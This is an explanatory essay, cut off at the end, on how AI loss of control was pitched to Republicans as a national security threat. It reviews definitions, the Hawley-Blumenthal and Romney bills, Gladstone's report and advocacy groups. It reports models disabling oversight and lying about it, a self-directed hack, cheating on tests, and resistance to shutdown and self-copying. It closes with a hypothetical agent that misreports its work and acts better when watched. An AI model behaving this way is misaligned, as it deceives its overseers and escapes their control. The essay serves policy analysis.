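# Presenting AI loss of control to Republicans as a national security threat

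## What does it mean to call AI loss of control a national security threat?

Loss of control means an AI system acting outside what its developers or operators intend, in a way they cannot readily correct or stop. Since 2023, a loose group of advocates, researchers and members of Congress has been telling Republicans that this is a danger to national security, as serious as a hostile state or a terrorist with a pathogen. They had a practical reason to address Republicans, who held the White House and both chambers of Congress from January 2025, so little could become law without them.

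National security threats usually involve an enemy, but loss of control in its simplest form does not. The dangerous system may come from an American company whose engineers meant well. People who want to connect loss of control to national security have handled this problem in different ways, including by dropping loss of control from the argument altogether.

### The basic terms

In a recent example of loss of control, an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own in July 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner, describes the bill that followed, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Whether the hack counts as loss of control in the full sense depends on how hard the model was to stop and on which definition is used.

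Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped write, gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment can cause loss of control, but so can a breakdown in a well-aligned system.

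An AI system schemes when it deceives its developers or operators, for example by hiding its abilities or evading oversight. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. The researchers were trying to draw this behavior out, so the result is good evidence that models can scheme but weaker evidence that they will do so unprompted.

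Misuse is harm done by people using AI as a tool, with the AI doing what its user wants. AI companies, for instance, have found in their own security analyses that state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. American security policy has a standard list of such dangers, made up of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks.

Misuse and loss of control overlap somewhat. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could deliberately release a highly autonomous system. A terrorist who releases a self-copying agent has both misused it and lost control of it. But a law can easily cover only one of the two, and the effect of several of the bills in Congress depends on that distinction.

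### How much control has to go?

Loss of control has no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, collected definitions and found that they differ on how capable the system must be, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they can get it back. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which nobody has control and there is no clear path to regaining it. They explicitly distinguish this from the everyday misbehavior of present systems. The consultancy Gladstone AI, in an action plan, described a system so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain its impact.

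By comparison, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists seven conditions for a "loss-of-control scenario," any one of which is enough. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the definition. Its conditions include subverting a shutdown mechanism and pursuing goals different from those the designers intended. Read literally, the condition about goals covers the agent that walked to the wrong spot looking for its coin.

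Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions encourage false alarms, so they propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but stay below the economic threshold that the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, which in practice means human extinction. Stix and colleagues admit that the boundaries are rough, and they placed their twelve scenarios on arbitrary scales, using economic impact as a proxy for severity and persistence. Still, this is probably the clearest account yet of what it means to say that loss of control threatens national security, namely that the damage would be large enough for the government to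 treat as a national emergency, whoever or whatever caused it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also uses graded levels, borrowing the intelligence agencies' practice of watching for warning signs. Its fifth level is a fundamental compromise of control with few options for containing the harm.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make the more basic complaint that most writers on the subject never define control. Their own definition is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a society can lose control of its food supply because AI disrupted it, even if no AI has taken control of anything. The definition is so broad that, by their own account, such losses have existed for a long time, which makes it a poor way to raise alarm. But it does draw attention to a step that people often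 assume and seldom explain, from losing control of an AI system to losing control of the things they care about. Anyone who tells a senator that a model that doesn't follow instructions is a security threat should explain how the first loss would lead to the second.

Experts also disagree about how close the danger is. In February 2026, five months before the OpenAI hack, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems did not pose immediate loss-of-control risks, partly because agents still failed at long tasks. By August the *Singapore Consensus* was pointing to new research on AI systems that resist shutdown or replicate themselves, and to agents with high autonomy in cyberattacks.

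### Three ways of joining it to security

The easiest way to raise AI with a security-minded legislator is to talk only about enemies. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Utah Republican Mitt Romney, would have barred the government from requiring the bill's pre-release evaluations to test for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would have regulated the misuse of AI for weapons and hacking but given the government no power over loss of control.

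Such a bill still accepts that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) could cause a catastrophe, and it sets up testing before release and a power to forbid release. But it leaves out the danger from the model's own behavior. Bengio and colleagues say that loss of control would require three things: a system with the capabilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them, and a setting that gives it the chance. A test for hacking skill would happen to detect some of those capabilities, but not the tendency to use them. A model that deceived its own developers would therefore pass the bill's tests if it gave no help with weapons or hacking.

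Supporters sometimes describe these bills as broader than they are. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the office of Senator Maggie Hassan, one of the 2024 Act's sponsors, says the bill deals "exclusively" with CBRN and cyber threats. But MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presents the same bill as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment". Titles and press releases are therefore a bad guide to whether a bill addresses loss of control. A loss-of-control bill is one whose text names AI acting outside human control as a risk that somebody must test for, report or stop.

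Hawley and Blumenthal's bill passes that check. It includes loss of control in a list of "adverse AI incidents", alongside weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, and would have the Department of Energy test for all of them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July 2026 House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. That bill also passes the check if those emergencies include a model acting on its own.

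Listing the two dangers side by side preserves the full concern, and Hawley and Blumenthal even give scheming its own entry. But their list gives no reason for placing an AI that no foreign power controls beside a foreign adversary. It also includes threats to critical infrastructure and the erosion of civil liberties and healthy labor markets, which makes support for the bill hard to interpret. Hawley's own statement, in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, opens with "Big Tech" and mentions national security in the same sentence as civil liberties and labor protections. A Republican could support such a bill to protect jobs, or because they dislike the companies, without considering runaway AI.

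*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and great-power rivalry, ties loss of control to an enemy, a rival state racing to build AI that far exceeds human ability. Other nations' survival would be at stake whether the rival lost control of the AI or kept control and gained overwhelming power. They therefore have reason to sabotage the project before either happens, and the paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

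This framing keeps the most frightening part of the original worry, that one country's failure could kill people everywhere, and presents it as a kind of threat that defense hawks already know how to think about. But the argument depends very little on loss of control. The other branch is enough to support the case for sabotage, so a reader can accept deterrence without believing that AI could ever escape anyone's control. The emphasis on a rival also draws attention away from American laboratories, even though the paper gives human extinction as the worst foreseeable outcome of an American crash program.

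### Why Republican support mattered

Federal policy on AI changed quickly after the 2024 election. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

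Under Biden, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to study the risks of advanced models. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security". His complaint should have worried anyone planning to present AI safety to this administration as a security matter.

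CAISI nevertheless kept a security mission. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement does not mention loss of control. The closest it comes is a plan to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems, so the concern about an AI hiding what it is doing appears only in connection with a foreign government.

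Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) saw the change as another sign that the administration put innovation first, though the center would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. Carvao (2025) called the change a pivot from reducing long-term risk to speed and global competition. MacKenzie seems mostly right about misuse, but Carvao has the better case on loss of control. However, the phrase "such as" leaves CAISI free to test for risks beyond the three examples given.

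Advocates thus faced a government that would listen to concerns about weapons and hackers but was suspicious of nearly everything else called safety. Its public position did not soften much. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* contrasted the appetite for such rules in both parties with White House warnings that regulation would hurt the United States in its competition with China. A year later, Trump still opposed regulation and Congress had no consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley is a prominent Republican ally for this cause, but he is not representative of Republicans. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that his continued push for AI rules put him at odds with much of his party.

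### How a bill moves, and what a signature is worth

Under the rules of Congress, it is nearly impossible to pass a bill without the majority party's consent. After a member, called the sponsor, introduces a bill, it is referred to the committee that handles its subject. Hawley's went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. As the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains, committees receive far more bills than they can consider, and the chair chooses which ones get attention. Every chair belongs to the majority party. The chair can schedule a markup, with or without a hearing first. At the markup, members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Majority leaders largely control what happens after that.

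Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president can veto it. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes three-fifths of the members, more than Republicans had, so a bill also needed Democratic votes. A bill that doesn't complete these steps within a single two-year Congress expires and has to be reintroduced. Romney introduced the 2024 Act on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has until early January 2027.

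Most bills never reach a vote, so sponsorship is the main countable evidence of support. A bill has one sponsor and any number of cosponsors, who formally add their names in support. The names are public and dated, so anyone can see who signed, from which party, and whether they signed before or after an event such as the OpenAI hack.

Cosponsorship is still a weak measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills* (2023) warns against treating it as a vote for final passage, because members sign for many reasons, some unrelated to the text. It quotes a study by the political scientists Rick Wilson and Cheryl Young, who found that cosponsors help a bill succeed, "but only barely". Everett Dirksen, an Illinois Republican, told the Senate in 1967 that he might put his name to a fifty-page bill without knowing what was in it, to avoid offending a colleague.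 Counting cosponsors also misses any member who shares the worry but signs nothing.

Sponsoring a bill is a somewhat stronger sign of a legislator's views than cosponsoring one, because the sponsor's name comes first and the sponsor has to answer for the text. But even sponsorship is evidence only about what the bill covers. Romney's name on a bill that covered only misuse shows that he took AI-assisted weapons seriously, but not what he thought about AI that nobody controls.

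## Who put the argument in security terms, and how does it run?

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department commissioned a study of advanced AI from the consultancy Gladstone AI. According to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, the job was worth $250,000 and came from the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with the spread of dangerous weapons. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI as a threat to the nation before Gladstone published its report in March 2024. Much of what advocates have since told Republicans is in the report and the hearing transcript.

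### The State Department report

In *Defense in Depth* (2024), Harris, Harris and Beall warned of both weaponization and loss of control. Poor security at American labs could let someone steal a powerful model and turn it against the United States, or a lab could lose control of a system it was building. They blamed both dangers on competition, which pushes labs to spend on new capabilities at the expense of safety and security, and argued that both get worse as the technology spreads. This is a better reason to treat the two together than any in Hawley and Blumenthal's list, because a single measure, such as controls on advanced chips, could reduce both.

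The authors spent thirteen months on the plan and spoke with more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies, safety groups and AI labs. The plan carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not the State Department's.

They borrowed much of their vocabulary from arms control and intelligence. They wrote that AI could create risks "like" weapons of mass destruction, and that the government should build an "indications and warnings" system for AI incidents, as intelligence agencies do for military attacks. They measured safety margins in "breakout" time, meaning how long someone would need to train, from scratch, a system that matched the best then available. In the executive summary, they mentioned human extinction only in a footnote, to explain that "catastrophic" includes it.

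Their proposals went much further than most Republicans would have liked. After some interim safeguards, Congress would create an agency with the power to license frontier AI, set criminal and civil liability for AI disasters, and define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. An international agency would follow.

Critics attacked the report at once. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, endorsed a social media post that apparently dismissed the report's survey of lab employees as unscientific. He had a point, because conversations with insiders show what they fear but are weak evidence of how likely it is. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, called the idea that open-source AI would cause extinction "very silly".

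The theft half of the argument was easier to tell as a story. In The Washington Times (2024), a conservative newspaper, Gladstone's Jeremie Harris described lab employees taking their laptops to Starbucks to work. That could anger a reader who had no view on whether AI might escape its developers' control.

### The 2023 Senate hearing

The hearing took place on September 19, 2023, before a subcommittee chaired by Maggie Hassan, with Mitt Romney as its senior Republican. Romney's written *Opening Statement* (2023) began with American strength and China's bid for supremacy in technology. In his spoken opening, which did not mention China, he said he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, and spoke of risks to humanity, national security and jobs.

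Most of the hearing, transcribed in the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), was about misuse, including terrorists' drones, engineered pathogens, deepfakes and new forms of fentanyl. Loss of control came up mainly because Hassan raised it. She worried about AI that behaved "in unintended ways" while managing critical infrastructure, and wanted research into systems that would not help criminals or do things their owners did not expect. Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had said in his opening statement that superintelligent systems did not exist and nobody really knew how to build them. He wanted the government to watch for them but thought there was "some time".

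Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, which researches defense and security, was the most useful witness for the later argument. He had worked on technology competition and risks at the National Security Council and the White House science office, according to his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). He said that no part of the government had clear responsibility for an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed. He proposed that independent assessors examine frontier models before and during training and again before release, and that the government be able to hold back any that were not safe enough.

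Alstott also told the senators that a new government body could begin with national security and public safety, because Americans agree a good deal about those even though they disagree about values. He was presenting security as common ground between the parties months before anyone had to consider how to approach a second Trump administration.

But the danger Alstott described in most detail was a lone attacker using AI to start a pandemic. RAND was then testing whether teams with AI could plan a biological attack faster than teams without it. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, later co-wrote a report that deals with "bad actors" who turn AI into a weapon, according to the Hoover Institution's summary. RAND's researchers helped make the case for testing and stopping models, but mostly because people might misuse them.

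The other Republican who spoke at length, James Lankford of Oklahoma, had a more familiar security worry, that a Chinese company might buy into a firm holding government data. He also said the idea of "bureaucratic flexibility" made the hair on his neck stand up.

### Who took the argument to Republicans

On the day Gladstone's report came out, Beall launched a political fundraising group called Americans for AI Safety. His partner was Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement. Beall had already written that the country needed safeguards "before we get an AI 9/11". The two men later spoke for separate organizations and have made rather different arguments.

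Beall became president of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr* describes him as the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and a regular commentator on Fox News. The AI Policy Institute names its own director, Daniel Colson, as the network's founder. MATS's *Peter Wildeford*, a profile of the network's head of policy, gives the network's purpose as building bipartisan support for policies that "prepare America for AI superintelligence". Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* reports that the network hired the lobbying firm Skyline Capitol and spent $130,000 across four filings. Both that page and a disclosure form filed with the U.S. Senate describe the issue as "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". The form puts the issue under the code for intelligence matters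 and lists former Republican congressman Chris Stewart among the lobbyists.

Stewart links several people and groups in this small field. He chairs the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, according to the institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). He also founded two political committees with Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Bipartisan Super PAC Network Aims to Put the Brakes on AI*. Carson is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who later served as Under Secretary of the Army.

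Carson's group has used security as one argument among several. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Carson called for oversight that protects "our national security, our families, and our workforce", as quoted in MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The group's defense program, which Morgan Plummer leads, has little to do with runaway AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Beyond Export Controls* lists the program's three subjects as competition and deterrence, the ethics of autonomous weapons, and the government's AI workforce.

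The Center for AI Safety Action Fund talks mostly about rivalry between states. In its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Varun Krovi, then the fund's executive director, praised the paper for its approach to deterrence and said that acting on it would "ensure U.S. leadership". The fund has asked for tighter chip controls, customer checks by companies that provide advanced models, and American leadership of the international network of AI safety institutes.

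Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI. In *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, written for the conservative site Townhall, Steinhauser (2025) warned that "our enemies" could use AI to take over power, water and communications systems. In February 2026, he and Carson endorsed a bill on AI standards and testing from Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. In *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), published by Young's office, Steinhauser praises the bill for shutting out foreign adversaries, and Carson says it will help America in "the global AI race".

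### Choosing the words

The Center for AI Policy left the fullest account of how an advocacy group chose its language. It was founded in 2023 to press Congress for binding safety laws and held 406 meetings with congressional offices in two years. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, wrote in 2025 that when his staff mentioned a ban or pause on superintelligence research, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. When they talked about mandatory security audits, offices invited them back and asked them to suggest edits to bills.

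This is decent evidence that audits were easier to discuss than a ban, but poor evidence that the word "security" helped, because an audit is also a much smaller request. When Green-Lowe's group rewrote its model bill in April 2025 to be "more Republican-friendly", it gave more work to private auditors and less to government officials, to suit Republicans' dislike of bureaucracy. The bill still included emergency powers over an AI escaping human control.

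The Center for AI Policy was willing to praise narrower bills. In its *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), Green-Lowe called Romney's bill a landmark and accurately described it as protection against weapons and cyberattacks. A few months later, he complained that it made no provision for misaligned AI. The group then ran out of money. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an essay by a former employee, argues for a successor that would speak openly of catastrophic risk "rather than in more immediately palatable language".

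Some conservatives think the palatable language is a trick. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (May 2026) covered Humans First, a group that grew out of a Center for AI Safety project and relaunched under Amy Kremer, an organizer of Trump's January 6, 2021 rally. The publisher Jordan Schachtel accused the group of selling regulation to conservatives by changing "the wrapper on a product". Kremer replied that the group had separated from the center before she joined, and that she took up the cause because of stories about chatbots manipulating children.

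Schachtel's complaint has some merit, since Green-Lowe openly describes changing his pitch to suit Congress. But it does not fit Beall very well, because he worked on AI at the Pentagon before he became an advocate and uses the same alarming terms about loss of control with technologists as with politicians.

### The argument in four premises

Beall's talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), given to an audience of technologists and policymakers, is one of the clearest versions of the argument. With some help from Alstott and the Gladstone report, it comes to this:

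1. A very capable AI system may pursue goals that its makers did not intend.
2. Such a system could attack infrastructure or resist being shut down.
3. The government must defend the country against that, whatever the attacker is.
4. Testing these systems, and being able to stop them, would make the country safer.

So the government should test frontier models and have the power to stop dangerous ones.

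Beall supported the first premise by saying that leading scientists and the heads of all the frontier labs took seriously the possibility of AI pursuing "goals we never programmed". This was not ideal evidence, because lab leaders have reasons to exaggerate the power of their products. By September 2026 advocates could point to events instead. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

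Those reports also support at least a modest form of the second premise. The legislators argued that if researchers cannot reliably prevent such behavior, much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk. Beall had gone further, saying that no army could defeat an escaped superintelligence and no firewall could contain it. Hacks of companies don't show that, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because an AI that people could eventually stop might still do enormous damage to a power grid first.

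If, as Beall's stronger claim holds, nobody can defeat an escaped superintelligence, then an emergency power to shut it down, one of the usual remedies, would come too late. Green-Lowe acknowledges this limit in his own bill, whose emergency powers he thinks would matter only if a rogue AI needed days or weeks to carry out its plan. The more dangerous the system, the more important it is to test it before release, and perhaps during training, as Alstott suggested.

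The third premise introduces the language of security. Beall compared the failure to prepare for AI with the failures of imagination before Pearl Harbor and 9/11, but human enemies carried out both of those attacks. Alstott made a better comparison, to the Federal Aviation Administration, which reviews rocket launches to prevent rockets from falling on people's houses, whether by accident or on purpose. This comparison makes the premise hard to deny. It also makes loss of control look like a public safety problem that a civilian regulator could handle without the Pentagon.

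### The weakest premise

A Republican could accept the first three premises and still reject the fourth, because China would carry on even if American law stopped American companies. Delaying the best American models could then leave the United States less safe. The Gladstone report itself conceded that excessive regulation might harm competitiveness.

Green-Lowe answers that nobody wins a race to build a misaligned superintelligence, because it would pursue goals that are terrible for Americans and Chinese alike. Caution would make America lose the race only if a reckless project would, by luck, produce an AI that shared its makers' values, and China were so close behind that three extra weeks of testing would let it pull ahead. He thinks it very unlikely that both are true. He adds that the security rules in his model bill would slow the leak of American technology to China, and so might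 widen America's lead.

This is a good defense of testing but a weaker defense of the power to stop a model. Only someone who already thinks alignment is very hard would find the first of his two conditions unlikely. And a model that fails its tests might have to wait much longer than three weeks. For longer delays, advocates need some agreement with China, as Beall says. He told his audience that America was in two races, one with China for economic and military power and another toward superintelligence, and that "conflating these races invites catastrophe". He said America should win the first, but the most it could do in the second was survive, and that would take a treaty.

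He acted on this in April 2026, when he went to Shanghai and Beijing with Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent and former National Security Council official, and the researcher Karson Elmgren. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote that cooperating with China on loss of control is "not a concession" but "a strategic choice". This message is awkward for Republicans who became interested in AI because they wanted to beat China.

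Another defense of the fourth premise is that control is good for American power. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026) says that many companies and agencies are delaying their use of AI agents because agents are hard to control. If that is right, better control would help the United States adopt AI faster, including in the military. This is probably the easiest version of the argument for a Republican to accept, although it applies more to unreliable products than to a superintelligence.

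Two doubts remain apart from China. Alstott told the Senate that the science of testing AI for dangerous abilities was "in its infancy", so a dangerous model might pass the tests. The power to stop models could also be abused. In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries that treating AI as a security matter will put it in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He accepts that the security risks are real, and proposes dividing the power among civilian agencies, Congress and outside bodies. Someone like Lankford, who distrusts bureaucratic discretion, would presumably want at least that division of power.

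### The coalition letter of September 2026

On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate leaders of both parties. The Alliance for Secure AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed, but the AI Policy Network did not. The signers asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

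The signatories use the language of existential risk much more openly than the Gladstone report did in 2024. In their second paragraph, they write that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They mention national security only once, later on, in a sentence that also refers to "the future of American communities", and they never mention China, foreign adversaries or weapons. They describe loss of control as something that has already happened, saying that models have escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and they accuse companies of not being fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models".

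The incidents of that summer probably contributed to the change, since advocates no longer had to compare AI to a bomb to make it sound dangerous. The letter's audience and signatories may also have contributed. It went to Democrats as well as Republicans, and its supporters ranged from the progressive group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who could agree more easily about technology companies than about China. Most of the letter is about the companies, which "cannot be trusted" to set their own safety rules.

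Conservatives had made a similar complaint to Trump four months earlier. In an open letter organized by Humans First, more than 60 of his allies asked him to require government review of the most powerful models before release. According to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026), they feared that "unelected elites" would have too much control over AI. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Steinhauser among the signatories, along with Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

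## Did the 2024 Preserving American Dominance in AI Act cover loss of control?

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, S. 5616, did almost nothing about loss of control. It would have let the Commerce Department keep a dangerous frontier model off the market, but only if the danger involved weapons or hacking. The bill began as a plan that Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Rhode Island Democrat Jack Reed and Maine independent Angus King sent on April 16, 2024, to the senators leading the chamber's work on AI. They turned it into a bill that December. Two years after the senators sent their plan, Bannon and his fellow signatories asked Trump for a similar government review of the most powerful models.

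### The April framework

The senators' letter (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024) named four "extreme risks": the development of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. Nearly all their evidence concerned deliberate misuse. They quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had told another Senate committee that a small group with powerful AI tools could secretly develop a new weapon. They also cited a writer who had got a chatbot to produce instructions for a dirty bomb. The closest they came to discussing an accident was a Homeland Security warning that biotechnology could lead to the "incidental creation" of new public health risks.

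The plan applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold the senators took from Biden's executive order. Developers would have to notify the government before training such a model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and get a license before releasing it. They could release low-risk models as open source but might have to limit riskier ones to vetted customers. *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* (Beal-Cvetko, 2024) likened the plan to the European Union's AI rules, a comparison unlikely to win over many Republicans.

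The senators left open which agency would do the evaluation before release, but they had already decided that the evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against the four risks.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, submitted *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) on May 17, the deadline for comments. MIRI called the plan "an excellent first step." The main change it asked for was to add tests for what it called model autonomy, such as a model attacking other computers to get resources, copying itself out of the lab, or manipulating its operators for its own ends. MIRI wanted the tests to begin during training because these dangers come from the model, not its users, and could appear before anyone outside the company had access.

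MIRI admitted that testing for autonomy would be hard, because experts would need to find out everything the model can do, and nobody knew how to tell when they had succeeded. Experts testing for misuse can instead pick the most dangerous actions and see whether a person can carry them out with the model's help. The difficulty of testing for autonomy is a fair reason for senators to begin with misuse, though MIRI thought it was a reason to start the research sooner.

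### How the review would have worked

The Senate text of the December 2024 bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The head of the office, an under secretary confirmed by the Senate, must have experience in national security. The staff must include people who know about AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The office would consult eight other government bodies, including the National Security Agency and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The bill authorizes $50 million for the office.

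The office would design an evaluation, and a company that wanted to release a model above the 10^26 threshold would run it and send in the results. The under secretary could then open a review and would have 90 days to finish it. Reviewers would ask whether the company had done enough to stop the model from producing outputs that raised CBRN or cyber risks above a baseline. If it hadn't, the under secretary could prohibit the release. The company could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

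Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and companies that broke the Act's other rules faced fines of up to $1 million a day.

The process before that point was gentler than the April plan. The bill dropped the license and the notice before training. A license bars a company from releasing a model until the government approves it, whereas under the bill the government would have had to act to stop a release. The bill doesn't expressly require a company to wait during a review, although Commerce could have added that requirement by regulation. Senator Maggie Hassan's office promised "a presumption of approval", and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* repeated the phrase. It doesn't appear in the bill, but it reasonably describes how the bill would probably have worked.

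MIRI had also asked for outside audits, arguing that labs shouldn't evaluate themselves. The sponsors' summary of the bill calls the evaluation "a take-home test", though a government office would have assessed the results, at least when it chose to open a review.

Other parts of the bill dealt with the supply of computing power. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud services would have to record who their foreign customers were, who ultimately owned them and where they would use the product, and report suspicious deals. Sales to Americans would be exempt from these checks. Owners of the largest data centers would have to report the centers' locations. Developers would have to meet cybersecurity standards designed to protect their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model.

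### What the office could not do

Section 5 excludes loss of control at every stage where the office might have addressed it. The standards for red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws, "shall only address" ways to reduce CBRN and cyber risks. The under secretary may not require companies to use the evaluation to test for anything else. A release can be prohibited only if the model is found to pose one of those risks to national security.

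Adding "loss of control" to these lists would not have been enough to fix the bill, because its drafters built the whole process around a human attacker. The baseline, for example, is what "a person" could do to create a threat without the model. That makes sense for a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen, but much less for a model that acts by itself.

The definition of "deploy" is a bigger problem. It covers only a developer giving people outside the company access to a model. A company could run a model internally for months, on its most sensitive work, without having to submit it for review. If the model copied itself to an outside server, that wouldn't count as deployment either, because the developer hadn't released it. The September 2026 coalition letter complained of loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, which the bill's review would have missed.

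### The openings that remain

A determined official could still have used a few of the bill's provisions to address loss of control. The most obvious is a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks posed by advanced artificial intelligence", which the under secretary would conduct at least every two years and send to Congress. The study wasn't limited to weapons and hacking, so it could have covered loss of control at length. But the first one wouldn't have been due until three years after the bill became law, in late 2027 at the earliest, and the office could not act on what it found. Loss of control is also an odd fit for "unforeseen" risks, since MIRI had described it to the sponsors in May.

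The bill's definition of red-teaming mentions "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which could include loss of control. The same sentence ends with "related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber risks", and lawyers could disagree about whether that phrase applies to everything before it. This would make little practical difference, because section 5 limits the required standards to those risks anyway.

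The term "cyber risks," which the bill never defines, is a better basis for covering loss of control. A model that breaks into computers without instructions surely poses a cyber risk, and the commands it issues are outputs. After the OpenAI hack of July 2026, an under secretary could have made a good case for testing whether models hack on their own initiative. That case would have seemed strained in 2024, and even now such testing would cover only one kind of loss of control.

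The protection of model weights might have done more good than any of these. The bill asks for standards to safeguard the weights but doesn't specify from whom. MIRI pointed out in its comments that security that stops a thief from taking a model will probably also make it harder, at least at first, for the model to copy itself out. So the bill might have reduced one loss-of-control risk by accident.

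### A model that lies but won't build a bomb

Suppose a company uses more compute than the threshold to train an agent that manages supplies for large businesses. In internal tests, the agent sometimes reports work it hasn't done, and it behaves better when it can tell that engineers are watching. It refuses all requests for help with weapons or malware, and it wouldn't be much use for either.

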